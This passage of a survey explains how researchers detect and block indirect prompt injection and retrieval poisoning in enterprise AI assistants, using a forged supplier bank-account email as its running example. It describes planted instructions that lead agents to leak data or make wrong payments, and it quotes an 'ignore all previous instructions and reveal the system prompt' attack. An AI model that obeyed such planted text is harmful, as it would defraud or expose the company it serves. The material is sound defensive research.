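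Part of the reason may be that attention doesn't always move in the expected direction. When Kawasaki and Lee examined one small model on AgentDojo, attention to the user's request increased during an attack in about 42% of its heads. Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's version keeps all the heads and gives each a learned weight. It reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62–0.65 after training on other data. The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo test had just 51 samples. Even so, a company should test such a detector on its own kind of documents before relying on it.

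### InstructDetector

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents InstructDetector, which reads the external text without the user's request. It runs the text through an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and records the last token's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the 14th of the model's 32 layers. It then pairs the text with the reply "Sure" and calculates gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. "Sure" is a natural reply to an instruction but an odd one to a news article, so the gradients should differ between the two.

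The detector keeps the gradients from the attention part of the 14th layer, shrinks them to 400,000 numbers, and combines them with the hidden state. A small neural network then predicts whether the text contains an instruction. It needed only 200 training examples.

The detector was 99.6% accurate on Wikipedia articles with instructions from the same source as the training data, and 96.9% accurate on news articles with instructions from a different source. TaskTracker scored 96.0% and 89.5% in the same tests. The detector's accuracy dropped to 69–74% when Wen and colleagues took the signals from a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. This supports the idea that the detector picks up the model's tendency to respond to instructions and not just unusual wording.

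Wen and colleagues also used the detector as a filter on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injection attacks, and the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 34% to 0.12%. This large reduction means little without a false-positive rate for the same documents, because a filter that deleted every document would bring the attack success rate to zero. The 96.9% accuracy doesn't provide that rate, since it combines missed attacks with false alarms.

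InstructDetector is a context-integrity check that uses internal signals. It can stop a text before the assistant's main model processes it, but it measures Llama's response to the text, not the main model's.

### RevPRAG

These three methods look for planted instructions, so there is no obvious reason they would detect a plain false statement about Northgate's bank. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) designed *RevPRAG* to detect false documents. They collected the model's activations when it received accurate passages and answered correctly, and when it received planted passages and gave the attacker's target answer.

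RevPRAG takes the last input token's activations from every layer and standardises them using the dataset's mean and standard deviation. It then converts them into a vector with a neural network trained to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds further apart. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG gives it the label of the closest of 100 labelled examples.

In tests with five models and three question sets, RevPRAG detected 97–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7% of correct ones. It did almost as well on HotpotQA when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, detecting 97–99% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagging 2–5% of correct ones. It also worked on open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last.

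These results are very good, but the comparison was easy. Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG only on correct answers and successful poisonings. They left out cases in which the model read a planted passage but still answered correctly, and cases in which it answered wrongly because of an honest mistake in a document. A company would have many cases of the second kind. The tests also had no equivalent of a genuine notice from Northgate, which would change the answer just as the fraudster's notice does.

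It's also unclear how much activations improve detection over the text alone. On HotpotQA, a conventional classifier that examined the retrieved passages detected 95.6% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, close to RevPRAG's 97.3% and 1.7% on the same model. RevPRAG had a clearer advantage on the other two question sets, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms.

### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

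Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five kinds of internal signal on the same attacks. Both work for Operant AI, a security company. They did not include TaskTracker, InstructDetector or RevPRAG, but they did adapt and test Attention Tracker alongside four other methods:

- PIShield, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate prompts that contain injections from clean ones.
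- An exposure probe by Dong and colleagues, trained to recognise when an agent has just read an injection.
- Role Confusion, which measures whether the external text looks like a system message inside the model.
- J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into words. A probe then looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, and 800 had done so on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks:

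| Signal | Ready before the answer starts? | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Yes | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | Yes | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |
| Role Confusion | Yes | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| PIShield | Yes | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| J-lens | No | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that the model resisted. On Gemma, PIShield had the best overall score, while J-lens did about as well as guessing on successful attacks. Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models.

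Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model can recognise an attack without falling for it. In one of their failed attacks, meeting notes contained a command to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. Qwen refused, though an injection that blatant probably leaves a strong trace in the activations. In a successful attack, a support ticket about travel expenses included an "internal note" asking for administrator login pages, and Qwen supplied likely addresses and default passwords. Attention Tracker may do better on attacks like this because it measures how much the model draws on the untrusted text when it starts to answer.

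The explanation is plausible, but the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length, wording or topic. Every prompt clearly labelled the task and the external content, which may have made attacks easier for Attention Tracker to detect and could help explain why it did so much better here than on AgentDojo's long tool outputs.

A company would want to know about both failed and successful attacks, since a failed attempt shows that someone is targeting it and a successful one needs a response within seconds. A single AUROC for all attacks doesn't show how well a detector finds each kind, and could lead a company to choose the detector that is best at finding the attacks its model already resists.

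Timing also affects what a company can do with an alarm. The first four signals are available once the model has read the prompt, so the system can block the answer before the first word. J-lens also uses the first 20 tokens of the answer, so it can't prevent the answer from starting, but it may still be early enough to stop a later tool call. The signals from RevPRAG, which reads the last token of the input, and TaskTracker come early enough to block an answer. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers, which the system would have to hold back while it compared them. Frequency counts come too late to protect the first employees who receive a false answer.

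### Who can read the signals

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations and attention, and for a closed model this is usually the provider. Hung and colleagues suggest that providers could share a summary such as the focus score, and Tan and colleagues expect providers to run RevPRAG themselves.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read all of the model's internal signals, but it may lose some efficiency. The fastest attention software doesn't return the attention weights that Attention Tracker needs. In one of Kawasaki and Lee's tests, switching to slower software raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. A probe on hidden states needed only 2.2 gigabytes.

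A company that rents its model can still count answers, schedule test questions and measure semantic entropy, since these need only the model's output. It can also run InstructDetector on a separate open model, as Wen and colleagues did to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running TaskTracker on a smaller model in place of the main one, but they did not test this. It would work only if both models reacted similarly to planted text. That is far from certain, because models reacted differently to identical attacks in Rall and colleagues' experiment.

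## The case for comparing the model's behaviour across prompts

When the purchasing assistant answers 7745, the number could have come from the fraudster's email, a genuine notice from Northgate or a typing error in an old invoice, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Monitoring can show that the assistant used to answer 2210, but other things may have changed in the same week. A more direct test is to ask the same model the same question with the same passages, leaving out only the email. If the answer reliably goes back to 2210, the email caused the change.

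The main argument for cross-prompt comparison is that it is a controlled experiment. Prompts are unusually easy to experiment on, because software can rerun them as often as necessary with one thing changed. Most versions work on a rented model, and they don't have to recognise suspicious wording or rely on the assistant's own account of its sources. The EchoLeak email caused Copilot to omit it from the sources listed under the answer, but rerunning the prompt without the email would still have shown its effect.

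The term "cross-prompt comparison", which researchers don't generally use, covers several methods that they name separately. Masked re-execution reruns the model with the user's request hidden, isolation gives the model one passage at a time, and context attribution measures how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. Traceback systems look for the documents behind a wrong answer after someone reports it.

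### MELON

An agent's tool calls normally depend on what its user asked for. If the agent follows a planted instruction instead, its next call depends mostly on the planted text and would be much the same whatever the user had asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this observation.

Take the delivery-date attack, where a retrieved email tells the assistant to look up the contract price. MELON does the following:

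1. In the normal run, the model receives the employee's question and the email, and proposes to look up the contract price. MELON holds this call back.
2. In the masked run, the same model receives the email without the employee's question. The prompt instead asks for a summary and tells the model to follow any instructions it finds first. The model again proposes to look up the contract price.
3. MELON adds the masked run's call to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
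4. It compares the call it held back with every call on the list. These two match, so it stops the agent before the lookup.

If the email had contained only delivery dates, the masked run would have produced a summary and no tool calls. The list would have stayed empty, and the agent could have carried on.

The list is necessary because the two runs can reach the planted task at different times. The normal run may finish the employee's task first, while the masked run, which has no other task, starts on the planted one immediately.

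To compare two calls, MELON writes each as a short line of text and turns it into a vector. With *c* for a call in the normal run and *h* for a call on the list, it raises an alarm if any pair satisfies

(c · h) / (|c| |h|) > 0.8

which is the cosine similarity used in some search systems. For emails it compares only the recipients, since the two runs might word the same message differently.

MELON could raise an alarm whenever the masked run makes a tool call, but this would also stop the agent when the model was about to ignore the planted instruction. Requiring a match limits the alarm to attacks that are taking effect. Zhu and colleagues also tested a detector that asked GPT-4o only whether each tool output contained an injection. With that detector, agents using GPT-4o completed 21% of their users' tasks while under attack, compared with 59% with MELON.

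The tests used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, and 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. The attack results below are averages over four styles of attack. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
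|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 75% | 64% |

MELON stopped almost all the attacks, but agents using it completed 7–12 percentage points fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them. Repeating the user's request after each tool output recovered some of the loss, and with this change GPT-4o completed 76% of tasks with an attack success rate of 0.3%. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and therefore the cost of a rented model, although the two runs can happen in parallel.

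With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues examined these cases and argue that they were real security risks, because the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source without checking them. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contained an instruction to transfer money to a given bank account.

They have a point about the risk, but paying bills is an ordinary job for a purchasing assistant. Every genuine invoice asks for payment, so the two runs could match on all of them, as they would on a forged one. The alarm then wouldn't help staff tell genuine invoices from forged ones. A company could exempt payments from MELON and have a person approve each one, which may be a better safeguard.

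MELON compares only tool calls, so it also misses attacks that work through the text of an answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed, and in 73% of them the attacker's goal needed only text in the answer, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. MELON would have missed EchoLeak, which sent out data through an image link in Copilot's answer, and it offers no protection against a false bank account number in an answer. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead, using GPT-4o and their strongest attack, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 17%, because the two runs worded their answers differently even when they made the same malicious call.

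The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of many masked prompts. If harmless calls have an average similarity score of 0.3, attacks average 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of an error with *n* prompts is at most exp(−2n × 0.2²). For 100 prompts this is about 0.0003. But the formula assumes that errors are independent across prompts. All the prompts go to the same model with the same email, so an email that causes an error with one may well cause errors with most of them. The experiments used a single masked prompt and attacks from a fixed list, but an attacker who knows about the masked run can try to make the two runs differ.

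### One vote for each passage

In isolation, the model answers the user's question from each retrieved passage separately. ReliabilityRAG, the contradiction-graph method, does this and uses the answers to decide which passages to keep. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, combines the answers into one. It was the first defence of this kind with a proof that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes.

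The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages, and the attacker has planted *m* of them. Among the genuine passages, let *a* be the number of votes for the correct answer and *b* the number for the most popular wrong answer. A planted passage can contribute only one vote, and it can't change the votes of the other passages because the model never reads them together. The attacker does best by giving all *m* votes to the strongest wrong answer, which then has b + m. The correct answer still wins if

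a > b + m, or equivalently a − b > m

The correct answer therefore has to lead by more than *m* votes among the genuine passages. The planted ones also push *m* genuine passages out of the ten, so for m = 2 the count covers the remaining eight. Three invented cases for Northgate's account number show how this works:

| Genuine votes for 2210 | Votes for the strongest wrong answer | No answer | Lead | Worst result after two planted votes |
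|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2210 wins, 7 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2210 loses, 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Tie, 2 to 2 |

In the first case, one old invoice gives an account that Northgate has since closed, and the guarantee holds easily. In the second, three old invoices give the closed account. Two planted votes for 7745 would not be enough for it to win, but two more votes for the closed account would make that account win, so the attacker could still cause a failed payment. In the third case, which is probably the most common in a company, few documents mention the account number, so the correct answer does not get much of a lead.

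Ordinary answers are harder to count than multiple-choice ones, because "2210" and "The account ends in 2210" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore takes the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within an answer doesn't help the attacker. It drops the keywords that appear in too few answers and has the model write a final answer from the rest. With the default settings and eight answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them, so one planted email can't get "7745" through by itself, but two could.

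The other version combines the passages as the model generates its answer. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, which limits a planted passage's influence on the total. This version needs access to token probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on questions from RealtimeQA, a set based on recent news, and Natural Questions, using passages from Google Search. To find the guaranteed accuracy, they worked out every response that an attacker with one passage in ten could cause and counted a question only if all of them were correct. These are the ranges for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B:

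| Question set | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed correct with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

RobustRAG's guarantee covers most multiple-choice questions that the system gets right, but only about half of the short answers. RobustRAG performed better against actual attacks than the guaranteed minimum. On short answers, poisoning and injection attacks succeeded 37–97% of the time without a defence and 3–15% of the time with RobustRAG. There was no guarantee at all when five of the ten passages were planted.

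Isolation also stops the model from combining documents. If an employee asks whether Northgate's March invoice charged the agreed price, the model needs both the invoice and the contract to answer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. Software can put several passages in each group, which helps with ordinary questions but weakens the guarantee. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so one planted passage spoils a quarter of the votes.

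A later test found mixed results. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) adapted the keyword version of RobustRAG and compared the same model's answers with and without the defence. On 100 Natural Questions items, the attacker's target answer appeared in 64 responses without the defence and 42 with it. On HotpotQA, the defence removed the target answer from 15 responses but added it to 15 others, leaving the total at 60.

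Voting may have done so badly there because HotpotQA questions often combine facts, although Dahal and Xiong didn't test this explanation. They also counted any answer that contained the target, even if the answer rejected it. When they used a language model to judge whether the Natural Questions answers endorsed the target, the number that did fell from 42 without the defence to 20 with it.

Ten separate passages require ten model calls, but this need not take ten times as long, because each call is short and the calls can run at the same time. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

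### Removing passages

In a removal test, an investigator deletes a passage, reruns the model and checks whether the answer changes. This is more flexible than voting because the model still reads the remaining passages together. It also works on tool outputs. For example, an investigator could delete one email from mailbox search results and see whether the agent still proposes to look up the contract price.

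Testing *k* passages by removing one at a time takes *k* + 1 runs, including one with all the passages present. This can miss an attack that uses several planted documents. Suppose two emails give the account ending in 7745, and either is enough to change the answer. If the investigator removes only one, the assistant still answers 7745 because of the other, so neither email appears to matter even though the two caused the wrong answer.

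Dahal and Xiong's experiments suggest that removing a single poisoned passage would often leave the answer unchanged. They planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 Natural Questions items, and 90 of the answers changed to include the target answer. Removing all the planted passages reversed 87 of those 90 changes. But in 91 of the 92 cases where the poisoned system gave the target answer, at least one planted passage could produce it alone.

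Testing every combination avoids this, since each passage is either present or absent, but the number of runs is 2ᵏ:

| Passages | One at a time | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Testing five passages is manageable, but an investigator who wants to know which sentence was responsible may have a hundred to test, and even one run for each takes a lot of compute.

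Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by testing a random sample of combinations and estimating the rest. Their method keeps the original answer fixed and measures how probable the model finds it when random parts of the context are missing. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *b* is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much part *i* contributed. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can be any number, because adding up contributions can give a value outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

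The two emails show why random combinations help. Suppose the model gives 7745 a probability of 0.95 if it reads at least one of them and 0.05 if it reads neither:

| Email A | Email B | Probability of 7745 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Present | Missing | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Missing | Present | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Missing | Missing | 0.05 | −2.9 |

The log-odds average 2.9 when email A is present and zero when it is missing, so its weight is about 2.9. Email B gets the same weight. Removing one email at a time would have given both a score of zero. The formula isn't exact, because it treats two emails as twice as strong as one, but it identifies both.

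ContextCite saves runs by assuming that most of the weights are zero. It fits them with Lasso, a method that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a model often relies on only a few parts of its context, so ContextCite can work with fewer runs than there are parts. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 runs for five whole passages would save nothing, since five passages have only 32 possible combinations.

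*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal, for instance by using a smaller model in place of the main one, but finds that smaller models reproduce the main model's scores less faithfully. The investigator also needs the probability of an answer the model has already given, and not every provider reports it. Without it, they can rerun the model several times for each combination and count how often the answer comes back, but this takes many more runs.

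Cohen-Wang and colleagues list detecting poisoning as one use of their method and report that it consistently identified such attacks. But the weights measure only influence, so a genuine notice from Northgate could score as high as the fraudster's email. The scores can narrow a hundred sentences to the two or three that a person needs to check, but that person still has to find out whether they are true.

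### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Removal tests cover only the text the model read, but an attacker may have planted more documents than the search returned. If so, deleting the ones that influenced one answer would let others take their place in later searches.

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searches for the whole set of poisoned documents after a user reports a wrong answer. It needs the question, the wrong answer, access to every document in the collection and use of the same retriever as the assistant, but not the internal parameters of the retriever or the model.

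Suppose the fraudster planted eight emails about Northgate's account, and the assistant retrieves five passages at a time. The first search returns five of the emails. RAGForensics instructs a language model to ignore its background knowledge and judge whether each email would lead to the answer 7745. The model flags all five, so RAGForensics sets them aside and searches again. The second search returns the other three emails and two invoices. RAGForensics sets aside the three emails, and the next search returns five genuine passages, so it stops.

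Removing only the first five emails would have left three in the collection. The loop also reduces the work because the language model checks a few passages per round instead of the whole archive. After the loop finishes, the investigator can ask the original question again without the flagged documents to confirm that the wrong answer has gone.

Some of the same researchers later developed RAGOrigin (2026), which Dahal and Xiong describe as tracing misleading answers to individual texts in the collection.

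*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents TRACE, which looks for words that strongly influence the model in several passages at once. It runs before the assistant answers, so it is more of a screen than an investigation tool. It calculates how much a small change to each token would affect the probability of the reply "Yes, the answer is:". This calculation requires gradients, so a company can run TRACE only on a model whose parameters it holds.

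TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. In its balanced setting, a phrase is suspect if it appears in at least four passages. TRACE then recalculates the influences with the suspect phrase as the reply, and raises an alarm if the same tokens stand out in at least three passages. If most of the passages came from the fraudster, the suspect phrase might well be "7745", and staff would see what answer the fraudster wanted the assistant to give.

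The balanced setting detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks, with a false-positive rate of 13%. Chen and colleagues also re-implemented RAGForensics and compared it with a more sensitive setting of TRACE, using three small models and three question sets:

| System | Detection rate | Seconds per question | Needs a reported wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 95–100% | 1–9 | No |
| RAGForensics, re-implemented | 85–99% | 5–17 | Yes |

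This comparison gives no false-positive rates, even though a more sensitive setting usually raises more false alarms. The attack also suited TRACE well. Each question had five planted passages that all pushed the same answer, and the system retrieved five passages. A single fraudulent email wouldn't create the repetition that TRACE detects, and Chen and colleagues say that such attacks are outside its scope.

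However, genuine documents can also create it. When Northgate's contract and invoices all give 2210, they agree on an answer just as planted emails would. Chen and colleagues tested 17 harmless questions for which at least three retrieved passages supported the correct answer, and the false-positive rate rose to 39%. Well-kept company records often agree with one another, so TRACE might be least reliable where records are best kept. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen, with further checks on whatever it flags.

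### What an investigator needs from the logs

A company can rerun a prompt only if it has kept everything that went into it. The wrong payment to 7745 might come to light a month later, when Northgate asks why nobody has paid. By then someone may have deleted the email, and the index may return different passages for the same question. The useful records are:

| Record | Why the investigator needs it |
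|---|---|
| The exact question, earlier conversation and system prompt | Small changes in wording can change the search results or the answer |
| The text and order of the retrieved passages, with their sources | The documents or the index may have changed |
| Tool calls and their outputs | They allow a replay without running the tools again |
| The model's version and settings | Another version may answer differently |
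| The user's access rights at the time | They determined which documents the search could return |
| The original answer | It is what the reruns have to reproduce |

Even with perfect records, one rerun proves little, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Suppose the full prompt gives 7745 in six runs out of ten. Even if the email had no effect, a single rerun without it would have a 40% chance of giving another answer. Ten such reruns without a single 7745 would be much better evidence, since the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 10,000.

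The company can also use the logs to find which other answers drew on the email and warn the employees who received them. But logs this detailed contain copies of contracts and private emails, so the company has to control access to them as carefully as it controls access to the originals. It also has to keep the logs out of the assistant's search index, or the assistant could retrieve the fraudster's email from them as if it were a company record.

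## The case for resistant models and limited permissions

Forged notices are hard to distinguish from genuine ones with filters, monitors or reruns, so some engineers treat detection as secondary. Some train the model to ignore instructions in documents, so that a planted command has no effect even if the filters miss it. Others assume the model will sometimes obey a planted command and limit what the assistant can do when that happens. A company can use both approaches.

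### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes that models rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs and other outside text. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them.

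To teach this, they trained a model on examples with conflicting instructions. The correct answer in each was the one the model would have given if it had never read the lower-ranked instruction. In the delivery-date attack, for example, the email contains both the date and an instruction to look up the contract price. The correct answer gives the date and makes no further tool call.

Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. That works for summaries, but a purchasing assistant has to act on some outside text, such as an invoice that asks for payment. Ignoring all such requests would make the model less useful, but following some of them requires it to judge which ones its user would want.

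StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the boundary between request and data easier for a model to learn. Software puts the user's request in one part of the prompt and the retrieved text in another, with reserved tokens between them. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the retrieved text so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The researchers then trained models on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction planted in the data. In both kinds, the correct answer responded to the user's request. Shbita and colleagues' later method also relies on reserved tokens.

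**SecAlign**, from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), also shows the model what not to do. Each training example has a prompt *x* with a planted instruction, a good response y₊ that answers the user and a bad response y₋ that obeys the attacker. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets the weight of the difference. Suppose the probability of the good response rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of the bad one falls from 0.4 to 0.1. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities.) The two logarithms are 0.69 and −1.39, so the bracket grows from 0 to 2.08 and the loss falls. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good response,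 whereas SecAlign's also lowers the probability of the bad one. The SecAlign paper reports attack success rates below 10% for a range of attacks, including some more sophisticated than those used in training.

Large developers use a similar approach called adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that it made Google's Gemini models harder to attack without noticeably hurting their other abilities. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack, presumably because they were also better at following planted instructions. The researchers don't consider training sufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack to train on.

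None of this training is aimed at false claims, such as the notice that Northgate has changed banks.

### What the developers' own figures measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan's researchers also wrote a paper on a large public competition in such attacks with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the version OpenAI used has 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The attackers' goals include stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

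*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Anthropic also uses 129 scenarios to test its models as browser agents, which read and click through web pages. VentureBeat reported the browser results for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5.

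| Model | Test | Attempts | Outside safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Not stated | On | 0% |

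If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured rate is 2.0%, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few scenarios where the model is more vulnerable. An attacker who found one of those scenarios would succeed much more often than average.

Anthropic and OpenAI may not have run quite the same test, so we can't conclude from their figures that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. For OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. The difference could come from the choice of attacks or from how each company set up the model. It is probably too small to explain the whole gap between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%.

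OpenAI also reports that Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks in an internal test and Astra resisted 99.79%. Successful attacks therefore fell 18-fold, compared with threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the internal test and the training approach both come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, so Astra had practised against similar attacks.

Anthropic and Google make less precise claims about their newest models. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it is "more resistant". The card also reports that, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists planted text may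 still help a dishonest employee.

Google calls Gemini 4 Argon its most resilient model yet against indirect injection, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, but that compares Argon only with Google's earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, considers its resistance "world class" but complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's safety report meant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training, safeguards at the time of use and monitoring as separate measures, so Google isn't relying on training alone.

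### Why some attacks will probably always succeed

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers shouldn't expect to fix prompt injection the way they fix SQL injection. Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query, so he thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

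He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software. With a language model, he argues, they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage, preferably with conventional software whose rules don't depend on how the model interprets its input. For instance, an assistant shouldn't have access to powerful tools while reading email from strangers. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

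OpenAI similarly said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and likened it to scams, which persist despite decades of countermeasures. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advised users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access. Eriksen, a critic quoted in the same article, objected that people were handing authority to systems without "strong isolation or a clear permission model".

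The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers challenges this view. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, since a model with that rate would still pass all 129 about 5% of the time. Real attackers also choose their attacks deliberately and revise the ones that fail. A company that processes thousands of outside emails a day could reasonably decide that even such a low rate is too high to let an assistant make payments.

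### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, probably the best-known attempt to build the limits into the system around the model. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan the work and another read the untrusted text, and adds rules about where data may go.

Suppose an employee tells the purchasing assistant to pay Northgate's March invoice:

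1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and no documents. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It searches the mailbox and finds an email with the invoice.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in two blanks, one for the amount and one for the account number. It has no tools. If the email also contains an order to forward the contract, this model has no means of forwarding anything.
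4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. A value calculated from labelled values inherits their labels.
5. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. If payment accounts must come from the supplier register, it refuses an account number from an email or asks the employee to approve it.

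The plan is complete before anyone opens the email, so nothing in the email can add a step. An attacker could still leave the steps alone and change the account number used in them. The labels are meant to catch this.

The protection depends on what the employee asks for:

| Employee's request | Planted text in the email | Result with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When will Northgate next deliver? | An order to open a web address containing the contract price | No effect, as the program has no step that opens a web address |
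| Pay Northgate's March invoice | "Our account now ends in 7745" | The rule on payment accounts stops the payment |
| Which account do we use for Northgate? | "Our account now ends in 7745" | The employee reads 7745 |

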